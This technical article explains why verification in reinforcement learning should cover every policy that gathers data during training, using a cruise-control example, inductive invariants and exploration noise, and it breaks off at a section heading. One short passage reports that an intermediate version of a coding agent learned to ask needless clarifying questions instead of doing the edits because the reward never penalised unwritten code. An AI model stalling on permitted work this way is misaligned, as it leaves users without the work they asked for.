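# Verifying every network that gathers data during reinforcement learning, not only the final policy

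## How reinforcement learning gathers data and what a verifier proves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. Nobody tells it which action was correct. A training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, and the agent improves over many rounds. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play games, control robots and fine-tune chatbots.

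A formal verifier tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input or starting state in a given set, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody ran. In reinforcement learning, verification usually comes after training. The methods reviewed in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) all start from a trained network and try to certify it before deployment. By then the agent has already acted, perhaps for a long time, under earlier versions of the network that the proof does not cover.

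The running example is a cruise-control agent that must follow the car ahead closely without hitting it. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) trained agents on a version of this task, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) verified neural networks for another. Here the state is the gap $d$ to the lead car in metres and the closing speed $v$ in metres per second, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. The action is an acceleration or a braking force. The reward increases as the agent follows more closely, and a crash brings a large penalty.

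### The training loop

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A network for cruise control can be small. The one in *NNV* (2020), a paper on a verification tool of the same name, has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a command every tenth of a second.

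Training goes round a loop. The current network drives for a while, and the software records each step as a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The training algorithm then uses this record to adjust the weights so as to raise the expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Changed weights make a new policy, and the new policy drives next. A whole run therefore produces a sequence $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, the learning process, and every member before $\pi_m$ is an intermediate policy.

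The first few networks to gather data will drive very badly, since their weights start out more or less arbitrary. The crash penalty doesn't help at first, because in plain trial-and-error learning it enters the data only when the agent crashes. The agent therefore learns to avoid collisions partly from its own crashes.

Supervised learning doesn't have this problem because the network never controls a car during training. The developer would collect recordings of good human driving and train the network to predict how the human used the pedals. A half-trained network would make absurd predictions, but the algorithm would only score them against the recording. In reinforcement learning, the half-trained network operates the pedals, and its mistakes also shape the next batch of data. For example, an agent that brakes too late sees many short gaps and few long ones.

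Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, distinguish on-policy methods, which improve the same policy that interacts with the environment, from off-policy methods, which improve one policy using data that another gathered. An off-policy learner can store old transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them many times, and it can learn from human drivers or a conventional controller. Gammelli and colleagues call the policy that generates the data the behaviour policy. Here the term means the complete rule that chooses actions, including any randomness added for exploration.

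Off-policy learning changes which policy poses the danger but doesn't remove it, because some policy had to act to produce the data. Most off-policy training repeatedly uses a recent version of the network, usually with added randomness, to collect more data. In the extreme case of offline learning, the algorithm works from a fixed log and gathers nothing new. The intermediate policies then never act in the environment, and the risk during data collection lies with whoever or whatever produced the log.

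### When failures during training matter

Safety violations during training often don't matter. Anderson and colleagues counted violations while two standard algorithms learned their cruise-control task over 100,000 steps. DDPG, a general-purpose method whose reward they had modified to penalise violations, averaged 4 per training run. CPO, which its inventors designed with safe exploration in mind, averaged 673. All of these violations happened in a simulator, so they hurt nobody, damaged no cars and used only computing time. If the final policy is good, a developer who trains in a simulator has little reason to verify the policies that came before it.

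The exception holds only while the simulator cannot affect anything that matters. For software agents, the equivalent is a sandbox. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, says that an agent that can submit forms or delete records must train on a copy of the site, a mock back end or a dry-run mode, and never on the live system. Agents explore during training, which includes pressing buttons their developers did not think about.

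Physical robots are the obvious case outside the exception. If the cruise-control agent learns on a test track because no simulator captures its brakes well enough, every intermediate policy drives a real car. There will be many of these policies, because algorithms that learn without a model of the environment often need a very large number of interactions, as Gammelli and colleagues note. The same problem arises when an agent that trained safely in simulation keeps learning after delivery, for example to adjust to worn tyres. Each update puts a policy on the road that did not exist when the engineers approved the car.

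Live services are a less obvious example, but some already train on data from real users. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains the model behind its autocomplete on users' reactions to its suggestions. By its own account, the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data from it took one and a half to two hours. At that rate, a version answers about 33 million requests in two hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for the company's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. They explain that the company trains on real use because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer.

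An intermediate version of that coding agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised code it had not written. The developers noticed only through monitoring. They do evaluate each new version before release, which is sensible, but this only samples the version's behaviour and proves nothing about the rest. The harm in this case is mostly annoyance. A developer might want more than a sample for a car, or for an agent that can delete a database.

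### What the verifier needs to know

To prove that a cruise-control policy never crashes, a verifier needs the policy, the set $S_0$ of states in which the drive may start, the set of unsafe states, and a model of how the world responds. The unsafe states here are those with $d \le 0$.

Reinforcement learning usually describes the environment by probabilities, for example that the lead car will probably keep its speed but might brake a little. A proof has to cover the improbable cases too, so Anderson and colleagues add a worst-case model, a function $P^\#(s,a)$ that gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a set containing every possible next state. In their benchmark, the lead car chooses its acceleration at random from a bell curve with the tails cut off. The cutoff makes a useful worst-case model possible, because a full bell curve would allow any acceleration, however unlikely, and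 no finite bound would contain them all.

With these pieces the verifier can ask where the car might end up. The states that a policy $\pi$ can reach from a set $S$ in one step are

$$\text{reach}_1(\pi, S) = \bigcup_{s \in S,\; a \in \text{supp}\,\pi(\cdot|s)} P^\#(s,a),$$

where $\text{supp}\,\pi(\cdot|s)$ means every action that the policy might take in $s$, however unlikely. Applying the same operation again gives the states reachable in two steps, then three, and so on. The reachable set collects all of them, together with the starting states. The policy is safe if this set contains no unsafe state.

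Computing the reachable set exactly is usually infeasible for anything beyond toy systems, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and may contain some unreachable ones. A common choice is a box, which stores only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. If the box contains no unsafe states, then no unsafe state is reachable, and the system is proved safe.

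### An invariant for cruise control

Following the car step by step has an awkward feature: the drive has no fixed length. An inductive invariant gets round this. It is a set of states $\phi$ that meets three conditions:

1. $\phi$ contains every starting state.
2. $\phi$ contains no unsafe state.
3. From any state in $\phi$, whatever the policy does and whatever the worst-case model allows, the next state is again in $\phi$.

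The car starts inside, one step never takes it out, so no number of steps does.

Here is a small invariant, adapted from the one Teuber and colleagues use. Suppose for now that the lead car holds a constant speed and our car can brake at no more than $B = 5$ m/s². If our car is closing at speed $v$ and brakes fully, the gap $d$ shrinks by $v^2/2B$ metres before the speeds match. Let $\phi$ be the set of states where $d > 0$ and, if $v > 0$, also $d > v^2/2B$. In these states, our car still has room to brake.

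A simple policy decides once a second. It holds its speed if the car would still be in $\phi$ a second later, and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. If the drive starts with a gap of at least 40 metres and a closing speed of at most 10 m/s, braking from there takes at most 10 metres, so the first condition holds. The second holds because every state in $\phi$ has a positive gap.

The third condition takes a line of algebra. After $t$ seconds of full braking the gap has shrunk by $vt - Bt^2/2$. The closing speed is now $v - Bt$, and the braking distance, $(v-Bt)^2/2B$, has shrunk by exactly $vt - Bt^2/2$ as well. The spare room $d - v^2/2B$ therefore stays constant until the speeds match, and after that the gap only grows. Holding speed is no threat either, since the policy does so only when the car will end the second inside $\phi$. (It is a dull driver. Once it falls behind it never catches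 up. But it is a safe one.)

The condition $\phi$ excludes more than crashes. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to brake, so it has 2 metres to spare. If it holds its speed for one second, it will be 2 metres from the lead car and still need 10 metres to brake. It has not crashed yet, but it will about a fifth of a second later whatever it does. An invariant has to exclude states like this, where a crash is unavoidable, as well as the crashes themselves.

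The result also depends heavily on the worst-case model. If the lead car can brake at just 1 m/s², full braking by our car reduces the closing speed by 4 m/s each second instead of 5. The braking distance from 10 m/s then grows to 12.5 metres, so the state with 12 metres of gap is no longer safe, even though our car and its policy have not changed.

### One output or a whole drive

Most tools for verifying neural networks answer a narrower question than the one above. They check whether the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a given set, without modelling what happens next. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. For cruise control, a reasonable check might be whether the network brakes fully whenever the gap is below 10 metres and shrinking.

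A network can pass that check and the car can still crash. If the car reaches the 10-metre mark with a closing speed of 15 m/s, it needs 22.5 metres to brake, so the network's correct output comes too late. Closed-loop verification avoids this mistake by treating the network and its environment as one system over many steps, so the result applies to the pair rather than to the network alone. *NNV* reports that a cruise controller trained on a linear model of the car worked well with that model, but every verification with a nonlinear model found the system unsafe.

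One way to do closed-loop verification is to unroll the loop for a fixed number of steps and track the set of reachable states. The resulting guarantee covers only those steps. Teuber and colleagues object that such bounds usually amount to seconds, while the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. Anderson and colleagues define safety over unlimited time, but in their experiments they checked only that no violation occurs within a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant.

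A true inductive invariant removes the time limit and makes the step-wise tools usable again. Once Teuber and colleagues have an invariant and a proof of which accelerations are acceptable in each of its states, they only need to show that the network picks an acceptable one everywhere in the invariant. A network verifier can check this because it concerns single outputs, and the result holds for a drive of any length. The hard part is then finding the invariant. Teuber and colleagues could take theirs from existing work in control theory, but for many environments nobody has written one down.

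### Safe, unsafe and unknown

A policy is either safe under the model or it isn't, but a verifier can give three answers. "Safe" means that the verifier has found a proof. "Unsafe" should mean that it has found a genuine violation, ideally with a witness, which is a concrete sequence of states that starts in $S_0$ and ends in a crash. A witness shows only that the crash is possible under the model, and it may rely on a manoeuvre by the lead car that the worst-case model permits but no real driver would attempt.

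The third answer, "unknown", comes mostly from over-approximation. Suppose a policy closes in fast only when the car is far away, so the states it reaches range from 5 metres at 2 m/s to 30 metres at 10 m/s, with gap and speed rising together. All of these states leave ample room to brake. But a box that covers them must also include the corner at 5 metres and 10 m/s, which the car never reaches and from which a crash is certain. The verifier can't determine from the box whether the car reaches that corner, so it returns "unknown".

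The usual remedy, as Marzari and colleagues describe it, is to split the region into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. Here, a few narrower boxes would fit the true states closely enough to exclude the bad corner. But the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case, and the verifier may run out of time before it finishes and also return "unknown".

An "unknown" verdict means that the attempted proof was inconclusive, so it is not evidence either that the policy is dangerous or that it is safe. For a finished network this is a nuisance, but the engineers can run the verifier longer or retrain. During training, somebody has to decide whether the network may drive before the next batch of data can be collected. A rule that admits only networks with a "safe" verdict will hold back some good ones, and how many depends on the precision of the verifier as much as on the networks.

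## Two different claims: a safe final policy and a safe training run

Suppose the cruise-control engineers get a "safe" verdict on the network they intend to ship. They now know that $\pi_m$ never crashes under the worst-case model, but not whether the car crashed on the test track while it was learning. To rule that out, they need a stronger claim that covers every policy in the sequence $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_m$ while it gathers data. People use the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" for both claims.

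The argument for wanting the stronger claim is short:

1. Every policy that gathers data acts in the world.
2. If one of these policies violates the safety requirement, the violation is real, however good the later policies turn out to be.
3. A proof about $\pi_m$ puts no constraint on $\pi_i$ for $i < m$.
4. So if violations are unacceptable, safety has to hold for every $i$.

### Objections to the argument

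Premise 1 is false for an agent that trains in a simulator, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning came from such agents. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concede this, but they expected training to shift into the real world for problems that involve people or very complex systems, because useful simulators of these are hard to build. Part of the difficulty, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error*, is that a simulated person would have to change strategy in response to the AI system as a real one does. The shift has partly happened. Cursor trains on live users, and some roboticists now train on physical robots.

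Premise 2 stands if the unsafe set contains only catastrophic outcomes. Saunders and colleagues distinguish merely poor actions from catastrophic ones, which a supervisor would reject under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car that is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, while driving too slowly is merely poor. We tolerate lesser errors from human learners, who stall the engine and scrape the kerb, and in training it makes more sense to limit such errors than to ban them.

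A penalty alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will cause only a few catastrophes early in training. This weakens a more tempting version of the objection, which accepts those few so that the agent can learn from them. Saunders and colleagues tested something close to this on three Atari games in which they had declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. After an initial period of human protection, one agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody stopped it from causing them. In two of the games, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent's catastrophe rate fell, but it didn't seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided catastrophes,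 it stopped seeing examples of them, gradually forgot how to avoid them, and caused another before relearning. Newer algorithms may forget less.

Premise 3 is a point of logic, since different weights make a different policy. The objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the early policies may not need a proof if something else keeps them from doing harm. That is true in restricted cases. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts. A barrier around the arm, or a switch that cuts the power when somebody comes near, protects people whatever the network does. A car in traffic is much harder to separate from people.

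The more general proposal is to have a human supervise training. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and replace each catastrophic action with a safe one. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers calculated that other Atari games would take years of human time.

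They had also chosen only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment. In cruise control, a supervisor has to act earlier. If our car is 12 metres behind the lead car and closing at 10 m/s, the supervisor has a fifth of a second to start braking, even though the crash is more than a second away.

Supervising a training run by hand is laborious. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots that learn on real hardware, notes that existing systems generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It proposes giving these jobs to a second learning agent, with the human as a backstop. That should save labour, but the second agent is also a learned system that makes mistakes, so it can't by itself support a claim that no violation will occur. For a short, slow run, a person who can stop the system may still be the sensible choice.

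### Three definitions of a safe run

The strictest formal version of the conclusion comes from Anderson and colleagues, in the 2020 paper whose worst-case model the previous section used. They write $\text{Safe}(\pi)$ for a policy that is safe in that worst-case sense, and they ask for a learning process in which

$$\pi_m = \underset{\pi:\ \text{Safe}(\pi)}{\arg\min}\ J(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Safe}(\pi_i)\ \text{ for all } 0 \le i \le m.$$

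Here $J$ is the expected total cost, which the agent minimises instead of maximising a reward. The final policy should be the best of the safe ones, and every policy before it should be safe too. The index starts at 0, so somebody has to supply a policy and a proof that it is safe before learning begins. In the paper's experiments, the researchers built this first policy by hand.

Two years later three of the same researchers relaxed the requirement. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, ask that

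$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{S}_{\pi_i}}(x \in S_U) < \delta \quad\text{for all } 1 \le i \le m,$$

where $S_U$ is the set of unsafe states and $\mathcal{S}_{\pi_i}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi_i$ visits. The index now starts at 1. They exempt $\pi_0$ because they assume no prior knowledge of the environment, and their algorithm lets a random, unprotected policy collect the first data. This is a reasonable concession if nobody has a model, but the exempt policy is also the one most likely to drive badly.

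A third definition is older and limits an average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced the CPO algorithm, give the environment a cost function $C$ next to the reward and require

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

For cruise control, $C$ could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The aim is for every policy in the run to respect the limit $d$. Competing primal-dual methods at the time adjusted a penalty on cost during training and guaranteed only that the policy they converged to would comply. So "Constrained Policy Optimization" already distinguished between a safe result and a safe run.

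| Definition | Requirement on each policy | Position of $\pi_0$ | What the definition still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case safety (2020) | No reachable state is unsafe | Needs a proof in advance | No violations, if the worst-case model is right |
| Bounded probability (2022) | A visited state is unsafe with probability below $\delta$ | Exempt | Occasional violations, and any number by $\pi_0$ |
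| Expected cost (CPO, 2017) | Average discounted cost is at most $d$ | The theory assumes it meets the limit | Violations, if the average stays low |

CPO doesn't quite guarantee its own requirement. The algorithm has to judge a new policy from data that the old one gathered, so it estimates the new policy's cost as if it would visit the same states. The estimate is good while the two policies behave alike, and CPO therefore caps the average difference between their action probabilities (measured by KL divergence) at a small number, here $\kappa$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy then satisfies

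$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost, in the state where it changes it most.

The second term can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, it is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs either 0 or 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive a more cautious update that keeps every policy within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical. The version they ran also relies on sampled estimates, and it sometimes produces a policy that breaks the limit. The next update then aims only to reduce cost, but it needs data collected by the policy that broke the limit.

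In their simulated locomotion tasks this worked rather well, and the average cost settled close to the limit. But limiting the average cost gives only weak protection against crashes. Because of the discount, a crash 20 seconds into a drive, at ten decisions a second, counts only 13% as much as an immediate one. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, point out that limits on average cost leave rare, severe outcomes uncontrolled. Among the robots they trained, the method with the lowest average cost (1.17) collided in 4% of trials, while their own method, which penalises the worst outcomes, had a higher average cost (1.52) but collided in 1.7%. Results varied a lot between runs, so the difference in collision rates may be noise. They ran their verifier only on finished policies.

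### How small risks add up

With either of the weaker definitions, a risk that looks negligible for one policy may not be negligible for the run. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $\pi_i$ causes at least one violation while it gathers its batch of data. The union bound, an elementary rule of probability, gives

$$P(\text{any violation in the run}) \le \sum_i p_i.$$

In a run of a million steps where the algorithm updates the policy after every 2,048 steps, about 488 policies gather data. If the engineers want at most a 1% chance of a violation in the whole run and divide that 1% equally, each policy may have a risk of at most $0.01/488$, or about 0.002%. The 1% bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, which is useful because each policy keeps most of the previous one's behaviour. The engineers could also give the early policies a larger share of the 1%.

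Suppose each of the 488 policies has a 1% risk of a violation, which might sound acceptable for a single test. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one violation in the run would be $1 - 0.99^{488}$, or more than 99%.

The $\delta$ in the 2022 definition limits the fraction of visited states that are unsafe, so it differs from $p_i$. Suppose every drive lasts 1,000 steps and ends in a crash. Only one visited state in a thousand is unsafe, so the policy satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0.2\%$ although it crashes every time. Even with $\delta$ at 0.002%, the million-step run could contain about 20 unsafe states on average. Limiting the risk for the whole run to 1% with a union bound over steps would require a $\delta$ of about one in a hundred million.

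The crashes that CPO's limit allows also add up over a training run. If the engineers allow an average of 0.01 crashes per drive, they allow about ten crashes over 1,000 drives, ignoring the discount.

Worst-case proofs don't have this problem. If all 488 policies are safe under the model, the run contains no violations under the model, and the same would be true for a million policies. But all the proofs assume the same worst-case model, so if the real lead car can brake harder than the model permits, that one error undermines every proof.

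### Evidence that intermediate policies fail

This distinction would matter little if policies rarely broke the rules during training. Checking that requires counting violations during training, but many evaluations use separate test episodes instead. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, the average cost over the entire training run, which includes all of the agent's experience.

In 2020, Anderson and colleagues counted violations this way for DDPG and CPO on ten tasks, including the cruise-control task from the previous section. Each algorithm had violations on eight of the ten.

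| Task | CPO, violations per run | DDPG, violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9,906 | 92.4 |
| Noisy road | 8,526.4 | 1,130.4 |
| Cruise control | 673 | 4 |
| Obstacle 2 | 118.6 | 96 |
| Road, 2D | 70.8 | 113.4 |
| Car racing | 22.4 | 4,956.2 |
| Mountain car | 3.6 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 0 | 107.4 |
| Road | 0 | 0 |

CPO had more violations than DDPG on five tasks and fewer on four. This looks bad for an algorithm meant for safe exploration, although CPO aims to limit average cost and a violation doesn't necessarily break that limit. It also did poorly in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, where it compared badly with methods that adjust a penalty during training. (Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, was one of the three who reported this.)

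The counts don't show how many of the intermediate policies were at fault, since one terrible policy could cause hundreds of violations, but one failed policy is enough for the argument. Even after training, both the DDPG and the CPO policy braked too late and hit the lead car in the example cruise control drives that Anderson and colleagues plotted.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, present evidence that safety does not necessarily improve steadily during training, so a developer can't count on being able to stop worrying after the first part of a run. They tracked a "safe rate" through training, the percentage of a given region of inputs in which the network obeys a stated rule. For a small wheeled robot, one rule was that it must turn right when obstacles are close on its left and in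 front. They called the method "semi-formal" because they estimated the network's range of outputs by sampling points, which is much faster than bounding it rigorously but can miss violations.

The safe rate started high in all three of Corsi and colleagues' tasks, which they attribute to the agents' habit of staying still or close to where they began. Later it roughly followed the agents' performance. But in the navigation task, the safe rate dropped again around epoch 25,000, long after the robot had learned to reach its targets, as the network tried shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The success rate stayed high, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed the drop.

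The drop shows that a later policy can obey a safety rule less well than an earlier one, and that a check at one point in training is a poor guide to the policy at other points. It doesn't show that the robot crashed more often, because the safe rate isn't a probability of harm. The rate gives every part of the input region the same weight, including situations the robot hardly ever meets, and the rules concern single outputs, not whole drives.

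### Verification in the loop for the sake of the final policy

Several methods run a verifier repeatedly during training, which sounds like a way to make the whole run safe. Usually the purpose is to obtain a better final policy. A recent example is the method that König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, published in November. Their policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests and are easier to verify than neural networks. They first train a tree in the ordinary way and then repeat three steps:

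1. The verifier follows the reachable states from the starting set for up to 200 steps. If it finds no violation, the procedure ends with a proof.
2. Otherwise, it traces the violating states back to earlier ones, from which the current policy appears to be heading for failure.
3. PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, trains the tree for another 100,000 steps. About half of the episodes start in the states from step 2. The result is the next candidate.

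They tested this on two standard control problems. In MountainCarContinuous, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. "Safe" has an unusual meaning here: the car reaches the goal within 200 steps, and there is nothing for it to crash into. None of the initial policies passed verification, and on average the verifier could prove success from only 55.7% of the starting region. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for the whole region, compared with 46 when the same loop ran without the special starting states.

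CartPole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, has a more ordinary safety requirement. The pole may not tip too far, and the cart may not leave its track. The number of steps for which the verifier could prove this rose from 63.8 on average to at least 92.7. No run reached the full 200, and in 40 of 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory. The policies also became worse at the task, with average return falling from 496 to 423 out of a possible 500.

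VESPA's verifier is useful for finding failures that tests would miss. König and colleagues took six CartPole policies with near-perfect returns and couldn't verify any of them for 200 steps. For one of these, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 from which it fails. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have found none of these failures.

But the method offers no protection during data collection. In each round, PPO gathers 100,000 steps and updates the policy about 28 times on CartPole and 156 times on MountainCarContinuous before the verifier checks the next candidate. The procedure discards a candidate that fails, but by then that candidate and its predecessors have already acted. On CartPole, an episode ends at the first unsafe state with a reward of −100, so training allows for violations, and the policy learns from them. Starting half the episodes close to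 failure makes violations even more likely. This is an excellent way to practise hard cases in a simulator, but on a test track it would mean repeatedly putting the car into the positions from which its last version crashed.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) has the same aim and the same gap. It divides the state space into boxes and trains a network that takes a single action throughout each box, which makes the trained system much easier to check. When a property fails, *Trainify* splits the boxes where the failure occurred and trains again, repeating this until the system satisfies all its properties. The method succeeded on six control problems. During training, however, the network's actions go to the environment unchecked.

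To make training runs safe, VESPA would at least have to verify the policy after every update and block it from acting without a proof. The median verification took 180 seconds on CartPole and 23 seconds on MountainCarContinuous. With 28 updates per round on CartPole and 156 on MountainCarContinuous, verification would take about 84 minutes and an hour per round, respectively. These figures are for single decision trees on two of the simplest problems in the field.

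## Which policy acts while data is gathered

Those estimates assume that the network the verifier checks also chooses the actions, which is often false during training. The software usually either adds random noise to the network's output or occasionally ignores it. In large training systems, the copy that acts may be older than the one being trained, and its weights may change during an episode. The run can therefore be unsafe even if every network in the sequence has a correct proof.

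### Exploration noise

An agent that always takes the action with the highest score from its network learns little about the alternatives, so most algorithms add randomness while they gather data. For continuous actions such as braking force, they often use Gaussian noise. The network outputs a mean, and the software draws the action from a bell curve around it. Engineers usually switch the noise off after training. A verifier that receives only the weights will check the mean, which is the right check for the finished car but misses the noisy actions the car takes on the test track during training.

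Anderson and colleagues define worst-case safety to cover every action the policy might take, and with Gaussian noise that means every acceleration. Mechanical limits on the pedals don't help, because full acceleration is still possible in every state. Such a policy is safe only if no sequence of actions could cause a crash, so its weights don't affect whether it is safe.

Near the edge of an invariant, ordinary draws are dangerous as well as extreme ones. Take the earlier cruise-control policy, which brakes at 5 m/s² when it has to, and suppose the gap is 10.2 metres and the closing speed 10 m/s, which leaves 0.2 metres to spare. If noise weakens the braking to 4 m/s² for one second, the car ends up 2.2 metres from the lead car and closing at 6 m/s. It then needs 3.6 metres to avoid a collision, so it will crash whatever it does next. With a standard deviation of 1 m/s², a draw at least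 this bad has a probability of about 16%. Draws more than three standard deviations from the mean are much rarer. At one decision a second, there will be about ten among the 3,600 draws in an hour, which might be tolerable under one of the weaker, probabilistic definitions.

One remedy is to bound the noise and include the bound in the proof. If the software cuts the noise off at 1 m/s² in either direction, a command to brake fully always produces at least 4 m/s² of braking. The invariant then becomes $d > v^2/8$ instead of $d > v^2/10$ while the gap is shrinking, and the policy may hold its speed only if the car would stay inside this smaller set even with the worst possible noise. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car needs a gap of 12.5 metres instead of 10. A higher cutoff allows more exploration but requires a larger gap. With a cutoff of 3 m/s², the guaranteed braking falls to 2 m/s²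 and the car needs 25 metres.

The other remedy is to check the action after adding noise, usually with a shield, a filter that replaces any action that could take the car out of the invariant. The noise can then have any distribution. If the filter checks the mean before the software adds noise, the car takes an action that the filter never checked. The same mistake is harder to spot in code that samples twice, once for the check and once for the brakes. The replacement action must also reach the brakes without noise.

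Agents with a short list of possible actions often use epsilon-greedy exploration instead. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action, which is the one its network rates highest. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, every action is possible in every state, so a proof about greedy actions doesn't cover the agent. The guarantee of SafeAdapt, a method for certifying regions of weights, covers only greedy actions. Suppose the options are to brake, hold speed or accelerate, and only braking is safe. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent picks a dangerous action at least 3.3% of the time. Training schedules often shrink $\varepsilon$ gradually, but even at 0.001, a million steps include about a thousand random actions. The same remedies apply here, so the software can restrict the random choice to actions that the proof allows in the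 current state, or check each choice before it takes effect.

### Two safe policies that are unsafe together

Even if nobody adds noise and every policy has a proof, the run can still reach an unsafe state if the weights change mid-episode. In a four-state example that shows this, every episode starts in S, and U is the unsafe state.

| Current state | Policy 1 goes to | Policy 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|
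| S | A | B |
| A | S | U |
| B | U | S |

Policy 1 goes back and forth between S and A forever. It would go from B to U, but it never reaches B. Its invariant is $\phi_1 = \{S, A\}$, which contains the start and excludes U, and policy 1 never leaves it. Policy 2 goes back and forth between S and B, with the invariant $\phi_2 = \{S, B\}$, so both policies are safe.

Suppose policy 1 takes one step, from S to A, and we then load the weights of policy 2, which goes from A to U. The run contains a violation even though every policy in this learning process satisfied $\text{Safe}(\pi_i)$. Each proof is correct, but it assumes that its policy starts in S, and policy 2 started in A.

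Something similar could easily happen with a robot that has to get round an obstacle. One of Anderson and colleagues' benchmarks has an unsafe box between the start in the lower left and the goal in the upper right. The task is symmetrical, so a policy can go up and then right, or right and then up. A policy that has only used one route may behave badly if it takes over beside the box on the other route.

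The simplest remedy is to change policies only at a reset. Each policy's invariant contains all the starting states, so a new policy begins inside its own invariant. This needs no extra proof, but the reset must actually return the system to a starting state. Ending the episode in software doesn't move a car back to its starting position or restore a deleted database. Some tasks, such as running a power plant, have no natural end.

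Alternatively, the software can switch as soon as the current state lies in the new policy's invariant. At A it has to wait, because A is not in $\phi_2$. One step later, policy 1 is back in S and the switch is safe. But if policy 1 went to A and stayed there, the software would never switch. The check also requires an explicit invariant and an accurate reading of the state. A proof that policy 2 is safe for 200 steps from S doesn't provide an invariant, and it doesn't cover a drive in which policy 2 takes over halfway.

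The third remedy is to require one invariant $\phi$ for all policies:

$$\text{reach}_1(\pi_i, \phi) \subseteq \phi \quad\text{for every } i.$$

If this holds, the weights can change at any step and in any order, because the next state is in $\phi$ whichever policy acts. In the example, no such set exists. It would have to contain S, and therefore also A and B, since one policy goes from S to A and the other from S to B. But policy 1 goes from B to U. The intersection of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ doesn't work either, because both policies leave S immediately.

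So a training run that has committed to $\{S, A\}$ must reject policy 2, although policy 2 is safe by itself. Rejecting it lets the run switch freely between the policies it accepts. The run could accept a policy that stays in S, or one that goes to A and back, regardless of what either would do in B.

Requiring the networks to share an invariant is only a modest restriction for cruise control. The set of states with enough room to brake is an invariant for any policy that brakes when it must, so a cautious network and an aggressive one can safely alternate. The method of Teuber and colleagues would allow this without extra work if the engineers checked every network against the same invariant. The method of Anderson and colleagues allows it between updates of the backup controller, when the network changes but the controller and its invariant stay fixed. When the algorithm computes a new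 controller, the invariant changes too, and a mid-episode change would need the same check on the current state as any other switch between invariants.

### Switched systems and the Simplex architecture

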